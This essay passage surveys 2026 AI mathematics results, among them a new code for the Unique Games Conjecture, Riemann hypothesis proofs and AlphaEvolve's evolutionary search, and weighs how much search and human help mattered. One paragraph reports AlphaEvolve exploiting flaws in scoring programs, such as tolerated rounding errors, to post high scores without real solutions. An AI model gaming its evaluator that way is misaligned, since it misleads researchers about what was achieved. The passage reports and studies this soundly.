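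Both halves of that name are old. In a Hadamard code, the message picks out a set of positions, and the codeword records, for every possible string of 0s and 1s, whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. A noise test flips a few digits of a string at random and checks that the recorded answer stays the same. If each digit has a 1% chance of flipping and the message picks out *k* positions, the answer stays the same with probability

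(1 + 0.98ᵏ) ÷ 2.

This probability is 99% for one position but 57% for 100, little better than a coin toss. Most ordinary Hadamard codewords therefore fail a noise test badly, and the new construction presumably had to avoid this problem.

Among the results here that an expert has assessed in print, this code is the strongest candidate for a new concept. A specialist who had worked on the problem for 17 years had not seen anything like it. The later description in more familiar terms doesn't make the code less new, because people explain most new things in terms of old ones. Even Kekulé's ring can be described as a string with its ends joined. But the model was filling a known gap, since theorists already knew that a better code might prove the conjecture and had tried others, called the long code and the short code.

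It is harder to say how much search this took, because a three-hour attempt leaves time for many false starts, which wouldn't appear in the finished proof.

### Three steps towards the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a formula called the zeta function lie on one vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. AI systems produced three results on the hypothesis in four months, and people contributed very different amounts to the first and the last.

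The first came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, looked for counterexamples and reviewed one another's arguments. The staff member's messages were mostly encouragement. The whole effort took 31 million tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the number the Navier–Stokes agents wrote.

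Anthropic describes the result as a combination of three lines of published work and the boldness to treat all the zeros at once. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to provide one. These accounts are compatible, because seeing that three old results fit together can be a new idea. Maynard also said that no approach of this kind could lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

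OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that still has most of the full hypothesis's consequences. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The experts' mistake about this problem should lower confidence in any list of problems that recombination can't solve.

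Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof seems closer to the second. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who gave a new proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis.

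Stepanov's argument uses a fact about polynomials. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, and a root of multiplicity *m* counts *m* times. So if someone can build a polynomial that has a root of multiplicity *m* at each of *N* points, then

*mN* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D* ÷ *m*.

With degree 1,000 and multiplicity 20, there can be at most 50 points. Higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have in the usual sense.

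Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. There Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with theta lifts, an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested studying the primes up to *X* with a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

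The most famous of these proofs also has the largest known human contribution. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days and supplied the starting ideas. One clue came from another AI result, an argument published by OpenAI that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's without multiplicity. Within weeks, Alpöge was using what one AI system had found by search as existing knowledge in work with another.

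Verification in Lean leaves no real doubt that the proof is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed both Lean's checker and a second, independently written one. The proof's novelty is much less certain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the proof's parts and finds several established tools besides theta lifts. But the original proof is 17 million lines long, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

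| Result | Search | Verifier | Human share | Was the method known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes blowup | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean, at the end | Staff chose problems, moved agents and shared insights between groups | Yes, with one large obstacle left |
| Unique Games Conjecture | One attempt (solved problems averaged about three hours) | Lean | Staff chose the problem | The plan was known, but the code was new |
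| More zeta zeros on the line | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 copies of Claude | Numerical checks, then Lean | Encouragement | Known results in a new combination |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude | Lean | Starting ideas and direction | Partly, and experts are still studying the rest |

### AlphaEvolve's visible search

Most of these searches took place inside a model's reasoning, where outsiders can't follow them. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does its searching in the open. Someone supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

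1. It picks a promising program from its database, along with some others for inspiration.
2. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and gives it a number.
4. The database stores the new version with its score. Better programs are more likely to become parents of later ones, but some variety survives, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

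This suits problems that ask for the best possible number or construction. One example is multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with as few multiplications of numbers as possible. The school method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

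The developers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one test they switched off the evolution, so the language model kept getting the same starting program instead of the best ones found so far. The results were clearly worse. This is among the most direct evidence that search adds something on open problems, since the model and its stored knowledge stayed the same and only the selection changed. It doesn't show that search could work without that knowledge. Without the model's knowledge of what a sensible change to a program looks like, the loop would produce mostly broken code.

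AlphaEvolve's results also depend heavily on the program that scores them. Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it was very good at exploiting flaws in the scoring programs. For example, if a program tolerated small rounding errors, the search might find a "solution" that scored well only because of those errors. Researchers can't use AlphaEvolve on problems for which nobody knows how to write a scoring program.

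### Failures and oversized searches

Companies seldom list their failures when they announce results. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of ten results, without a success rate. The October release is more informative because Aaronson gives the number of problems tried. The model solved 10% of them, which is remarkable for questions that whole communities had worked on. Nobody can yet say whether the other 90% needed new concepts, more search or just a second attempt.

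The list did not include a proof that P ≠ NP, the central open question of computer science, though Aaronson assumes that one was attempted. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that the company had tried GPT-6 Astra on other major problems without success, and that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. OpenAI's agents solved one of the six Millennium problems open at the start of September, though staff had taken agents off the others before the end.

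Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the Riemann hypothesis is not a cherry-picked example, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch. The argument is a good answer to the claim that AI systems solve only problems that happen to be easy for them, but it doesn't provide a success rate or separate Claude's ability from Alpöge's.

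A better design chooses the problems in advance, so that nobody can quietly omit the failures. In the spring of 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave AI systems ten research problems and had the answers graded. Scientific American reports that at least one system got six or seven essentially right. Ten problems are too few for fine comparisons.

A large search also doesn't prove that the problem needed one. If each of *N* independent agents has a chance *q* of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is

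1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

With 10,000 agents and *q* = 0.0001, the chance of success is 63%. If *q* is 0.01, success is almost certain, but 100 agents would already have had a 63% chance, so most of the money spent on the other 9,900 would have been wasted. The success of 10,000 agents is consistent with either value of *q*. OpenAI's agents also shared their work, so their attempts were not independent, and we can't use the formula to work out how much the sharing helped.

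Researchers could directly test how much search matters by giving one fixed model, without internet access, the same few hundred open problems with one agent, then ten, then a hundred, and publishing every failure. If the number of solved problems barely rises, the model solved them mainly with stored methods. OpenAI's results so far hint that the need for search varies greatly from problem to problem, since one attempt was enough for the Unique Games Conjecture. However, a newer model made that attempt, so the comparison with Navier–Stokes is only rough.

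### Research without a proof checker

Most science has nothing like Lean. In 2025, more than 50 physicists built CritPt, a test that covers part of the gap between exams and research. It has 71 problems of the size a junior researcher might get as a first project, with unpublished answers that a program can check. The best model at the time, GPT-5, solved about 4% of them without tools and about 10% when it could run code. Those scores are now too old to describe the leading models.

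CritPt's design is still instructive because only the examiner has a verifier. A model can test special cases or check that its units agree, but it doesn't find out whether its answer is right until it has finished. To succeed, it needs good judgement along the way. However, every problem has a definite answer that a physicist already knows, so CritPt tests new combinations of known physics more than new concepts.

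Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested it in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by comparing research proposals from 49 specialists in language technology with a language model's proposals on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know which were which gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of ten for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The model used brute force, generating 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 5% of them were distinct, so sampling more would soon have stopped helping.

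In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. New reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and on many measures the AI lead disappeared or reversed. An idea can look new on paper because experienced people already know that such ideas don't work. The study used a 2024 model and covered one field of research, so it is stronger evidence of the danger of judging ideas by their descriptions than of what current systems can do.

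A searcher could still cope with many bad ideas if it could recognise the good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points either way, so even 60% is not clearly better than guessing.

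Weak judgement limits what search can achieve. Suppose a system generates eight proposals and picks a winner through three knockout rounds of pairwise comparisons. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, the best proposal wins with probability 0.6³, or 22%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins 46% of the time, and with a perfect verifier it always wins. Generating more proposals adds more rounds in which the best one can be eliminated.

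This may help to explain how the same generation of models can prove famous conjectures and fail to pick which of two research plans experts prefer. But the experts' verdicts in *TASTE* are opinions about proposals, and Si and colleagues found that such opinions can change once someone does the work, so a model that disagrees with the experts is not necessarily wrong. To find out, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair, which would take 18,400 hours for the whole set at 100 hours per proposal.

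### Models that know only the past

Another way to test invention is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether the model can make that discovery. The examiner then knows the answer, which can't be in the training data.

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did a modest version of this in 2019, in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a simple model on the abstracts of scientific papers. It gave every word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then ranked materials by how close their lists were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the rankings, they retrained the model on papers up to various past years and checked which materials were studied later. The top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics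 were about eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years.

The model did no search beyond sorting a list, so the result is good evidence that published text contains useful combinations that nobody has yet written down. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because the model predicted what scientists would study, and they may have been following the same hints. The task also required no new concept, because "thermoelectric" was already in the model's vocabulary.

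Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test: training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be very strong evidence that a system can form a new concept, provided that nobody steered it with leading questions and its training data included no later text, such as a modern preface or a misdated scan. A failure would mean much less, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, and the model might fail because it was weak at physics in general. Examiners could check for this by also giving it ordinary physics problems from 1911, and by recording how many theories it tried before it gave up.
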